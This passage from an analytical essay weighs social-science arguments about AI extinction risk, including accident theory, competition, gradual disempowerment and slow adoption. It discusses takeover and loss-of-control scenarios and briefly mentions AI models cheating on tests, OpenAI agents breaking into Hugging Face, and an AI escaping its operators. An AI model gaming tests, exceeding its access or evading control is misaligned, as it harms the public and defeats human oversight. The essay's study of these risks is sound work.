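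Other sociologists have argued that the method pays too little attention to power. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* objects that it separates a technology's development from the wider social context and says too little about the groups that are supposed to connect them. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, criticise it for emphasising what groups do rather than the structures they act within. A woman who wanted to cycle in 1880 had less influence on the bicycle's design than a racer did, and most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would kill have no influence on the design of AI. Even if groups of people shape a technology, they won't necessarily make it safe.

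### What computer scientists leave out

The most exact account of what goes missing is by Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Their subject is fairness in machine learning, not extinction. Programmers learn to treat a component as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything outside it. The authors argue that this habit fails for fairness, because fairness is a property of a whole court system or labour market, and the software is only one part of that. They describe five traps:

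1. In the framing trap, the designers model too little of the system in which they want a social goal to hold.
2. In the portability trap, they move a tool from one social setting to another where its assumptions are false.
3. In the formalism trap, they replace a contested idea such as fairness with a formula that can't capture its full meaning.
4. In the ripple effect trap, they overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
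5. In the solutionism trap, they never consider that the best answer might not involve technology.

*Science and Technology Studies*, an online teaching text, illustrates the framing trap with a courtroom example. A model predicts how risky a defendant is, but a judge decides whether to detain them, and only that decision has consequences. Suppose the model labels 30 of every 100 defendants high-risk in each of two groups. Judges detain all 30 in both groups, but they are more suspicious of the second group, so they also detain 20 of its other defendants, compared with 5 in the first. In total, they detain 35 from the first group and 50 from the second. A researcher who audits only the model will find nothing wrong because it labels both groups high-risk at the same rate.

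Bostrom's paperclip machine is a clear case of the framing trap, because the scenario leaves out the machine's owner, its electricity supplier and the police. Including people in the analysis can raise or lower the estimate of danger. For example, a model might pass its safety test because it nearly always asks permission before doing something risky. If a busy operator, tired of the requests, then sets the system to approve them automatically, the test will have made the system look safer than it is, because it left out the operator.

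Some extinction scenarios do take society into account. Carlsmith's second premise is about the incentives to build and deploy dangerous systems. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell discusses AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. Rivalry between the United States and China drives much of its plot. It has two endings, depending on whether a small committee decides to slow down, and in one of them AI kills everyone. The scenario's account of politics may well be wrong, but politics is central to the story, so the charge of determinism fits it much less well than it fits Good.

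### Libraries, markets and language models

Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans make a different objection in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that it is a mistake to regard large models primarily as intelligent agents.

They start from the fact that people have always depended on tools for using what other people know. Writing, print and internet search, which they call cultural technologies, pass information on. Markets, bureaucracies and elections are social technologies, which also condense information so that large numbers of people can coordinate. A price, the standard example, is useful because it leaves out nearly everything. When drought ruins the wheat, the price of flour rises, and a baker uses less of it without needing to know about the drought.

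On this view, a language model similarly condenses an enormous body of human writing into a statistical summary that people can query and rearrange. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. People see a mind in the model because they habitually treat large, impersonal systems, such as states and markets, as characters. Shalizi (2025) calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

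If that is right, the important questions about AI are like those about the factory and the printing press, namely who gains, who loses work, and whether culture becomes more uniform. Farrell and colleagues point out that earlier societies built institutions to limit the damage, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, and that these came only through sustained effort. They consider the story of superintelligent agents a distraction from such work. They concede that an artificial system could in principle someday have the capacities of an intelligent agent, but they deny that language models are such systems, any more than library catalogues were.

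### Systems that work alone for hours

That comparison was easier to accept in March 2025, when the paper noted that even the newest models regularly began from dialogue with a human user. An agent in 2026 also begins with an instruction, but software then runs the model in a loop. The model proposes an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back into the model. This can continue for hours with nobody watching. The model may still be a statistical summary of text, but unlike a library catalogue, the system around it takes actions that change the world.

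Farrell and Shalizi have kept to their position. In *AI as social technology*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, they argue that anyone who expects large models to grow into agents with their own motives misunderstands what the models are. They note that training uses optimisation to adjust a model, but the finished model is not itself an optimiser, and they cite research finding that models become more of a "hot mess" the longer they reason. Taking over from humanity would presumably require sustained effort, so this incoherence would offer real protection. How much protection is uncertain, because agents can stay coherent long enough to finish work that takes a skilled person a day, and the length of task they can manage has been growing.

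*LLMs as cultural technologies (2025)* quotes an earlier and weaker defence, Farrell's remark in August 2025 that even Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had begun to play down AGI. It is weaker because readers who discount Altman's enthusiasm as salesmanship have the same reason to discount his modesty.

The description of models as retrieval also fits less well than it used to. A model that proves a previously unproved theorem can't have retrieved the proof, although the mathematics it draws on already existed. Farrell and colleagues could answer that a powerful cultural technology would recombine what people know in this way, and they did predict that AI might speed up science by doing so. But if "cultural technology" covers that much, the term no longer rules out the abilities that worry people.

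A system can be both a social technology and an agent in the sense that matters for safety. A company coordinates information among thousands of people, and it also pursues aims, signs contracts and fights attempts to close it down. A social technology can also do great harm without being an agent. The Knight Institute essay gives the example of Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The statistics had no goals or will to survive. Comparing AI to a bureaucracy therefore helps show how it might go wrong, but offers little reassurance that the harm would be limited.

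The argument is strongest as a criticism of what technologists believe about institutions. Farrell and Shalizi report that, shortly after Donald Trump's second election victory, one of them asked somebody close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US government, whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and most of the jobs would have to go anyway. Farrell and Shalizi respond that much of a bureaucrat's work is trading off goals that have no common measure, such as war production and civilian needs, and that optimisation can't settle such conflicts. The remark is one anecdote, but it shows somebody using a prediction about technology to avoid a political argument.

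### Dafoe's reply: competition can remove the choice

Dafoe began his doctorate in a department at Cornell that was prominent in the constructivist study of technology. He told 80,000 Hours that when he wanted to explain large historical trends, his teachers dismissed the project as determinism, a position they said nobody serious held. In his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*, he tries to defend a version of that position that doesn't attribute a will to machines.

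In Dafoe's account, every group is at first free to ignore a new technology. Once one group adopts it and gains a military or economic advantage, the others either adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Critics of determinism have long argued that technology only opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

A small advantage can be enough if it lasts. Take two equally rich countries, one growing at 3% a year because it uses the technology and the other at 1% because it does not. After ten years the first is about 22% richer, and after fifty it is about 2.7 times as rich:

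(1.03 / 1.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 2.7

His main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the government took central control of gunmakers and paid them not to make guns. Historians dispute how thoroughly Japan gave up firearms, and many villages kept them to drive animals off crops. In 1853 the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more. Within about fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. The sea had protected Japan's choice for two centuries, until the gap in power between Japan and the West grew too wide.

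Competition forces groups to adopt a technology only when it gives a real advantage, rivals can reach those who refuse it, and no higher authority or agreement restrains everyone. If the pressure is weak, a group can hold out for generations. The United States lost little by cancelling its supersonic airliner in 1971, even though Britain, France and the Soviet Union continued with theirs.

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad examined technology adoption across countries since 1820 and found that it was faster when power was spread among more states, which makes competition sharper. They argue that leaders promote new technology to avoid vulnerability to attack or coercion. This is statistical evidence that rivalry speeds adoption on average, but it doesn't show that any country was unable to refuse a particular technology.

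Dafoe thinks constructivists missed the mechanism because of their methods. Wars are common over centuries but rare in a laboratory's daily life, so researchers who study meetings will find people making choices, while those who study long-run trends will find constraints. This seems right, and it means much of the two sides' evidence doesn't conflict. The theory now suits Dafoe's employer, which is one of the competitors, but he published it in 2015.

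### The race to build AI

Dafoe's mechanism fits the companies' behavior well. By 2021 Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had not released to the general public. It could wait only as long as its competitors did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and about ten weeks later Google announced a public rival.

The argument applies less well to states. Technologies as general as electricity have usually changed military power slowly, mostly by making whole economies more productive, so a government that adopted AI a year or two late might lose little. A delay would matter more if AI began to speed up its own development, because a short lead could then grow. There are also few competitors, and they all need advanced chips from a few factories. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of these chips to China. That political decision changed who could compete, as the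 constructivists would expect, but the United States made it out of fear of a rival.

Competition doesn't favour every dangerous kind of AI. A company gains nothing from a system that ignores its instructions, and customers will avoid one that deletes their files. So competition should improve control where failures are frequent and harm the company. It does much less to prevent failures that are rare, appear only in more capable systems, or mainly harm other people, because testing thoroughly for them takes time and brings no visible advantage. Dafoe's thesis places the environment above military and economic competition as a further level of selection, because a society can beat all its rivals and still destroy what it depends on. The same reasoning would apply to a company or state that won the AI race with a system it could not control.

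The hardest thing to establish is how much of the race is real. Dafoe accepts that people mostly act in anticipation of competition, long before anyone loses a war or goes bankrupt, and that an observer could equally say that ideology drives them. Constructivists prefer the ideological explanation, and add that talk of an inevitable race discourages citizens from trying to stop it. If two companies each speed up because they believe the other will, their behaviour fits both explanations.

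The two accounts predict different outcomes if a leading company stopped development for a year while its rivals continued. Dafoe's theory predicts that the company would lose customers, staff and investment until it either resumed or ceased to matter. If it kept its position, the competitive pressure would have been largely a shared belief, which governments and companies would find much easier to change. Anthropic's temporary pause in some of its training this year is weak evidence, because a brief interruption does a company little harm on either account.

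## Social science arguments that raise the estimate of risk

Competition can push an organisation into using a dangerous technology. For about half a century, sociologists have studied whether organisations can run such technologies safely, mostly by looking at reactors, spacecraft and weapons. Much of this research suggests that people should be more worried about AI, although critics of the extinction claim often expect knowledge of institutions to make people less worried.

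### Perrow on normal accidents

Early on 28 March 1979, water pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Other instruments suggested that the reactor held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

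In *Normal Accidents* (1999), the sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory around the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which he traced to two properties of the plant itself. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't see at the time. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs and a hundred parts form 4,950, so no designer can check every combination. The second is tight coupling, which means that a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time, leaving no slack for working out what has gone wrong. A shorter text, also called *Normal Accidents*, gives a university as an example of complexity without tight coupling. A university can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision, whereas a failure in a dam quickly causes other parts to fail.

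Perrow thought that serious accidents were inevitable, though perhaps rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Adding safeguards doesn't reliably help, because each one makes the system more complex. Tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown at Chernobyl, according to the publisher's summary of Perrow. Better management also has limits, because complex systems need operators who can improvise, tightly coupled systems need strict central control, and an organisation can't easily provide both.

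An abstract of the book warned that experts might find errors in it, because Perrow was an outsider to every technical field he covered. Engineers could have complained that he was writing outside his field, as Mueller complains about computer scientists.

Large groups of AI agents seem to have both of Perrow's properties. They act within seconds, and they can affect one another in ways nobody designed, as OpenAI's agents did this year. But operators who accept some loss of speed can loosen the coupling of software by adding delays, requiring approvals and keeping backups. Perrow's theory also predicts only that accidents will happen, and gives no reason to expect one that kills everybody.

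### Vaughan on the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Complexity had little to do with the accident, since engineers had known about problems with the seals for years.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how engineers at NASA and its contractor came to accept damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. They had designed the boosters on the assumption that hot gas would never damage the seals. When they found damage after an early flight, they analysed it, concluded that the margin of safety was still adequate, and flew again. When later flights caused worse damage, they widened the range they considered acceptable. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it, and nobody had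 to break a rule. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers asked for proof, which the engineers couldn't provide because no shuttle had flown in such cold. The company's managers then withdrew the advice. The culture had reversed the burden of proof, so people had to show that the launch was unsafe.

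This mechanism may fit AI companies better than Perrow's does. If a company sees a model cheat on a few tests, investigates, finds no harm and releases the model, that amount of cheating becomes the baseline for the next one. Vaughan's account also suggests that hiring conscientious people won't be enough, because most of the engineers and managers she studied were conscientious. Her account covers only one case, though, and NASA flew 24 successful shuttle missions before the Challenger disaster.

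### Sagan and the case for reliable organisations

Some organisations run hazardous technology with very few accidents. Researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control in the 1980s and found crews that trained constantly, reported their own mistakes and let junior people stop an operation. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features that such studies recommend, including independent backups, authority for those closest to the danger, a strong safety culture, and learning from near misses. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, quotes a summary of the two schools of thought on accidents. One holds that good design and management make extremely safe operation possible, and the other that serious accidents are inevitable.

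In *The limits of safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test of Perrow's theory, since no American weapon had ever exploded by accident with a nuclear yield. Sagan found a long record of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm linked to other bases. The alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin was wired wrongly, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

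Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells another of Sagan's cases, which involved no faulty equipment. During the same crisis, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California fitted nuclear warheads to missiles, then launched another missile from the base because a test was scheduled. If the Soviet Union had known about the warheads, it might easily have mistaken the test for an attack.

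In *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract, Sagan gives three reasons why such organisations can't be fully safe. Extra safety devices often share a hidden weakness, so one fault disables several. Failures spread quickly through tightly coupled systems. Members protect their own unit's interests, sometimes through cover-ups, so the organisation learns little from its near misses.

A defender of high reliability can answer that the weapons never went off. UNIDIR warns against taking much comfort from that, and a short calculation supports the warning. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion were 1% a year, the chance of 80 years without one would be

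0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 45%

At 0.1% a year, the chance of a clean record would be about 92%. The clean record therefore favours the lower annual risk by only about two to one. Near misses provide more information, but people interpret them in opposite ways. The incident with the officer on the runway is evidence both that the last safeguard worked and that every earlier one had failed.

The Berkeley findings are real, but AI companies lack some of the conditions behind them. A carrier crew repeats much the same operation thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, while a leading AI company replaces its main system every few months. Unlike navies, AI companies can run the same system through a million simulated emergencies. How much that helps depends on whether the system behaves the same way in a real emergency.

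### Kasirzadeh's two kinds of existential risk

Accident research deals with single events, while *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, also covers smaller harms that add up. The paper calls a catastrophe decisive if superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. It calls a catastrophe accumulative if a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

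She illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated video has made public argument almost impossible, and attackers can reach national infrastructure through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments that no longer trust one another fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In a healthier society, the same attack might have caused only a month of severe disruption.

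Suppose a society starts with a resilience of 100 points, loses 5 points a year to new disruptions and repairs 4. After 40 years it is down to 60, and a 70-point shock, which it would have survived at the start, destroys it. If it repaired 5 points a year, the damage would not accumulate. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether repair keeps up with damage, and Kasirzadeh assumes in the story that it doesn't.

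She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows that harm can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, and most economies recovered within a few years. Her argument is more convincing for a severe global crisis than for extinction.

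The hypothesis still matters for estimating the total risk, because the four-step chain covers only the route in which a machine takes power, and Mueller's objections are mostly to that route. If those objections reduced its probability to 1%, and an accumulative collapse had a separate 3% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, the total would be about 4%.

### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

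The most developed scenario of this kind has no collapse in it at all. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future while every AI system does roughly what its owner asked. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, although nothing guarantees that they will.
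2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces human work and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so losing influence over one makes it easier to lose influence over the rest.
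6. In the end people can't command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps can't even feed themselves.

In their economic argument, Kulveit and colleagues note that consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy and that workers have received about 60% of its income for over a century. Firms serve people because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to break this link, since a firm that insists on human decisions would lose to one that doesn't. People might also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would speed up the change.

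Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If workers earn 60 units in an economy of 100, and the economy grows to 1,000 while their share of income falls to 6%, they still earn 60. They can afford as many manufactured goods as before, or more if prices fall, but their share of all spending is a tenth of what it was. If the price of land has risen with the size of the economy, their wages also buy only a tenth as much land. Kulveit and colleagues think AI firms could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities became unaffordable.

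States have listened to their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, work and fight. Governments funded by oil need less from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Even dictators have depended on soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would need even less from its citizens.

Harmful ideas have had a natural limit, because an ideology that destroys its followers loses the people who spread it. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers. The early evidence for this is slight. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot developed an unstable persona called Sydney. After stories about it entered later models' training data, users could draw out similar behaviour from other companies' models with a few lines of text.

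Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one social system to keep another in check, for instance by having the state tax AI companies and pay everybody an income, would only move the problem. Citizens would come to depend on the state for their living at the same time as the state stopped depending on them.

That reply is good but not decisive. Democratic governments protect pensions because retired people vote in large numbers, even though they do little paid work. Norway has lived partly on oil for decades and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Kulveit and colleagues could correctly answer that Norway still needs its workers and soldiers, and that no state has ever been able to do without people entirely. That also means nobody has evidence of what such a state would do.

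The sixth step is the weakest as an argument for extinction. People could lose control for good and still live comfortably. Extinction would also require that the AI economy take the resources people need to live, and that no remaining human authority be able to set aside enough farmland to prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. Much of the remedy it proposes comes late in that path, through managing how AI enters society and meeting people's basic needs, and governments already know how to do some of that.

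### Jedlička's objection that society would fight back

These scenarios contain little of the resistance found in labour history. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this complaint about Kasirzadeh and about Kulveit and colleagues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He credits them with bringing politics and economics into the subject, but thinks they remain technological determinists at heart. In his view, their feedback loops only make things worse, and the citizens in their scenarios do little about the decline.

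Jedlička asks scenario writers to specify social mechanisms, by which he means recurring causal processes that shape how people take up a technology. One mechanism is interpretation. What people believe about AI can change what happens whether or not it is true, just as a bank can fail because depositors believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Beliefs can also lead to organised action, as when English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, or when Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Early choices can be hard to undo. An Act of 1846, for example, settled which railway gauge Britain would use. The effects can also differ between countries, and Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections to absorb shocks that might cause turmoil in the United States. Some people will grow attached to AI companions while others will resent being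 managed by machines, and he can imagine the two groups becoming political enemies.

He argues from these mechanisms that what he calls the social singularity could come before the technological singularity, the supposed threshold at which AI development accelerates sharply. The social singularity is a break in how society behaves, caused by people expecting that threshold. If the break were strong enough to redirect AI development, predicting superintelligence would have helped to prevent it.

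Some of the criticism of these arguments is too harsh. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes local recoveries, and she says that researchers still need models of when corrective feedback stops working. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that economic power would bring political influence and that AI policing could stop unrest before it began. But Jedlička is right that they assert this more than they show it. Neither paper specifies how strong a protest movement would have to be to succeed, or in which country it would fail first.

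The scenarios could, to a fair extent, supply what he asks for. For example, a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that workers lose this leverage as AI takes over their work, while their grievance grows. The outcome therefore depends on timing, and a scenario could specify which occupations lose their leverage first and whether they organise before that happens. The screenwriters went on strike while studios still needed them. A scenario could also include differences between countries if it explained what happens to a country that holds out. Dafoe's account of competition is one possible explanation. Predicting when a revolt will break out is much harder. Jedlička concedes that nobody does this well, and that his paper doesn't turn its mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios.

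Not all of his mechanisms reduce the danger. He notes that a government might crush a revolt and entrench the existing order for decades, and that conflict over AI could lead to war. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves in future because they have often done so before. His paper gives good reasons to doubt a smooth slide into disempowerment, but it widens the range of possible outcomes to include both better and worse ones.

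### Serious harm without extinction

Other scholars expect AI to do great political damage but think the extinction claim is a poor guide to that damage. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (October 2026), the political scientist Nicholas Grossman agrees that existential risk deserves some attention, but argues that present harms often come from people overrating the technology. In his account, the US military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children. He also cites testimony from Israeli officers who felt absolved of killing civilians because a machine had picked the target, and a lawsuit alleging that the insurer UnitedHealth used an error-prone model to deny claims.

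Grossman's cases are more relevant to the extinction claim than he suggests, even though the systems involved were not superintelligent and had no goals of their own. Officials handed life-and-death decisions to software that wasn't good enough to make them, while humans remained formally in charge. If institutions do this with weak systems, they will probably do it more readily with strong ones, which gives an AI with bad goals more opportunity to act on them.

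In an interview with Chris Hedges, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)* (2026), the historian Jill Lepore worries about a small Silicon Valley elite that wants to replace liberal democracy with automated systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar outcome arising from incentives, but Lepore holds particular people responsible. Her account is more hopeful in one respect, since voters and courts can oppose a group of people more easily than a set of incentives.

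Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury argue that fear of falling behind is pushing organisations to adopt AI faster than anyone can make it safe (*AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, European Consortium for Political Research, October 2026). They compare AI with steam power, whose industrialists claimed that innovation was moving too fast to regulate while boilers kept exploding into the early 1900s. With both boilers and social media, they write, those who moved first took the benefits while people with little say suffered the harms. They would accept rapid adoption only if safeguards kept pace.

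Boilers eventually became much safer. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state introduced detailed rules, and engineers soon wrote a national code. This precedent supports the claim that competition delays safety, often with many deaths as a result. It also shows that institutions caught up, which was possible because each explosion killed only a tiny share of the population and everyone else could learn from it.

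### Mueller on rivalry between states

Mueller regards rivalry between states, and the military uses of AI that it encourages, as the most realistic danger. This is consistent with his view that general intelligence in machines is a myth, because a government can fight a war with narrow systems that obey orders perfectly.

Security experts disagree about where the danger in that rivalry lies. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of papers from the University of Pennsylvania, examines whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. The contributors also discuss whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive power to more actors. They agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. One proposal is an "AI cartel" that would separate civilian from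 military applications.

Mueller's warning is more worrying when combined with Sagan's research. A country that fears a faster opponent has reason to speed up its own decisions, which tightens the coupling of systems that already had too little slack. It also has reason to remove the people who slow those decisions down. Arms Control Wonk describes the Soviet submarine B-59, which American ships were forcing to the surface with depth charges in October 1962. Three officers voted on whether to fire a nuclear torpedo, and one, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.

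A nuclear war started by such an error could kill hundreds of millions of people, and perhaps billions through famine, though most likely not everyone. Such a war could start without superintelligence or a machine with a will of its own.

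## The argument from slow adoption

Institutions can hand decisions to AI only as fast as they adopt it, and most organisations adopt new technology slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, used this observation to build the best-known alternative to the idea that superintelligence is imminent. They argue mostly from the history and economics of technology, so the complaint that computer scientists ignore society hardly applies to them.

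*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, classes AI with electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects but took time to spread and remained tools. It rejects technological determinism and predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades. It also calls superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. The essay presents its view as a description of present AI, a prediction, and a recommendation about how to treat AI. That makes the view harder to test, because someone can give up the prediction and keep the recommendation.

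Narayanan and Kapoor predict what they consider the median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it. Carlsmith, too, thought it most likely that no existential catastrophe would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the most likely future even if the remaining risk of extinction is far too high to ignore.

### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention (methods that make AI more capable), innovation (applications built with those methods) and diffusion (the adoption of those applications). They expect each stage to have its own pace. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, gives an example from law. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

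Each stage of adoption can delay the next. Narayanan points out in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology* that a model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. A product built on the model may be wrong too often for a lawyer to trust. Users then have to learn how to work with it, and firms may have to change how they bill and who checks the work. Changes to how a firm works are the least predictable because many people have to agree to them. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

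Narayanan's favourite case is radiology. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan doubts the growth is because radiologists are still better than AI at some identifiable task, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

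In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply the slow-adoption argument to safety. They argue that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, so there are many opportunities to intervene along the way. This resembles the argument from checkpoints, but adds historical evidence about how long the stages last.

The argument from slow adoption has two gaps. First, "deployment" has to include what developers do with their own models, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had no customers yet. Second, diffusion figures describe typical users, but a catastrophe could start with the least cautious one. If 999 of 1,000 power companies refuse to let an AI agent control their equipment, adoption is slow, but the thousandth may still share a grid with the others.

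### Forty years to electrify a factory

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920 and, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), 80% by 1930. The economic benefit also came late. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that productivity growth in American manufacturing rose markedly only after the First World War.

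Much of the delay came from how factories were laid out. A steam engine drove a factory's machines through shafts and belts, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand close to it. According to History News Network, owners at first just replaced the engine with an electric dynamo, which barely improved productivity. Eventually they realized they could spread a factory over a single floor, arrange it to suit the flow of materials, and give each worker a separate motor. Workers who could start and stop their own machines made more decisions, so they needed more training and different contracts.

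Steam power was no quicker to produce gains. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old belts. The client will hardly notice if a report takes an hour to write instead of a day but still waits two weeks for a committee to review it.

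The comparison is weak in other respects. Factory owners had to wait for power lines, cheaper motors and the end of their old buildings' useful lives, whereas AI reaches anyone with an internet connection on the day of its release. Unlike electric motors, AI agents can also help with their own adoption by rewriting the old software they have to work with. They can often use the same email and forms as human employees, so the firm may not need to rebuild anything. Finally, new firms can organise themselves around AI from the start and take business from those that don't. These differences are reasons to expect adoption to take years instead of decades in much office work. They matter less in hospitals and courts, where law and liability cause most of the delay.

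### When one step gets faster

Suppose that a new drug takes 12 years, 4 for discovery and 8 for clinical trials. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, that step takes 0.4 years, and the whole process takes 8.4. The overall speed-up is

12 / 8.4 ≈ 1.43

Even instant discovery would bring the total down only to 8 years, a speed-up of 1.5. The slowest step sets the limit, however clever the AI is at the other one. The result changes a lot if AI shortens the trials as well:

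| Discovery (years) | Trials (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 | 1.43 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 | 2.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 10 |

AI might shorten trials by finding suitable patients sooner or by replacing some tests with simulations. It could do less to shorten the time a drug needs to show its effects in the body, or the five years of follow-up a regulator might require. The table also leaves out the possible gain from choosing better drugs to test. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail. If AI chose better candidates and only eight in ten failed, the same trials would produce twice as many medicines, though each would take as long as before.

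The drug example supports Narayanan and Kapoor on economic growth, but it doesn't carry over well to catastrophe. Much of the delay in AI's benefits comes from rules, which slow only those who follow them. Drug trials take eight years because people want to know that a medicine is safe, but someone trying to make a pathogen would skip them, and so would an AI system that had escaped its operators' control.

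### Adoption and work in 2026

The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same adoption figures. More than a billion people now use AI, and no earlier technology reached so many so soon after its launch. Narayanan and Kapoor respond in their guide that having access to AI is not the same as using it. They reported in September 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its models that reason before answering on any given day, almost a year after those models were added. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but much of this use was for tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen from 11% to 12% in a year.

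Data on hours of use also suggest slow adoption. Narayanan's slides cite early estimates that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes in a 40-hour week. These estimates date from before agents could work alone for hours, so they may be a poor guide to 2026.

Spending on AI is evidence against slow adoption. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Growth has sped up, though it normally slows as a company gets bigger. User counts can include people who are only curious, but customers rarely keep paying for something they don't use.

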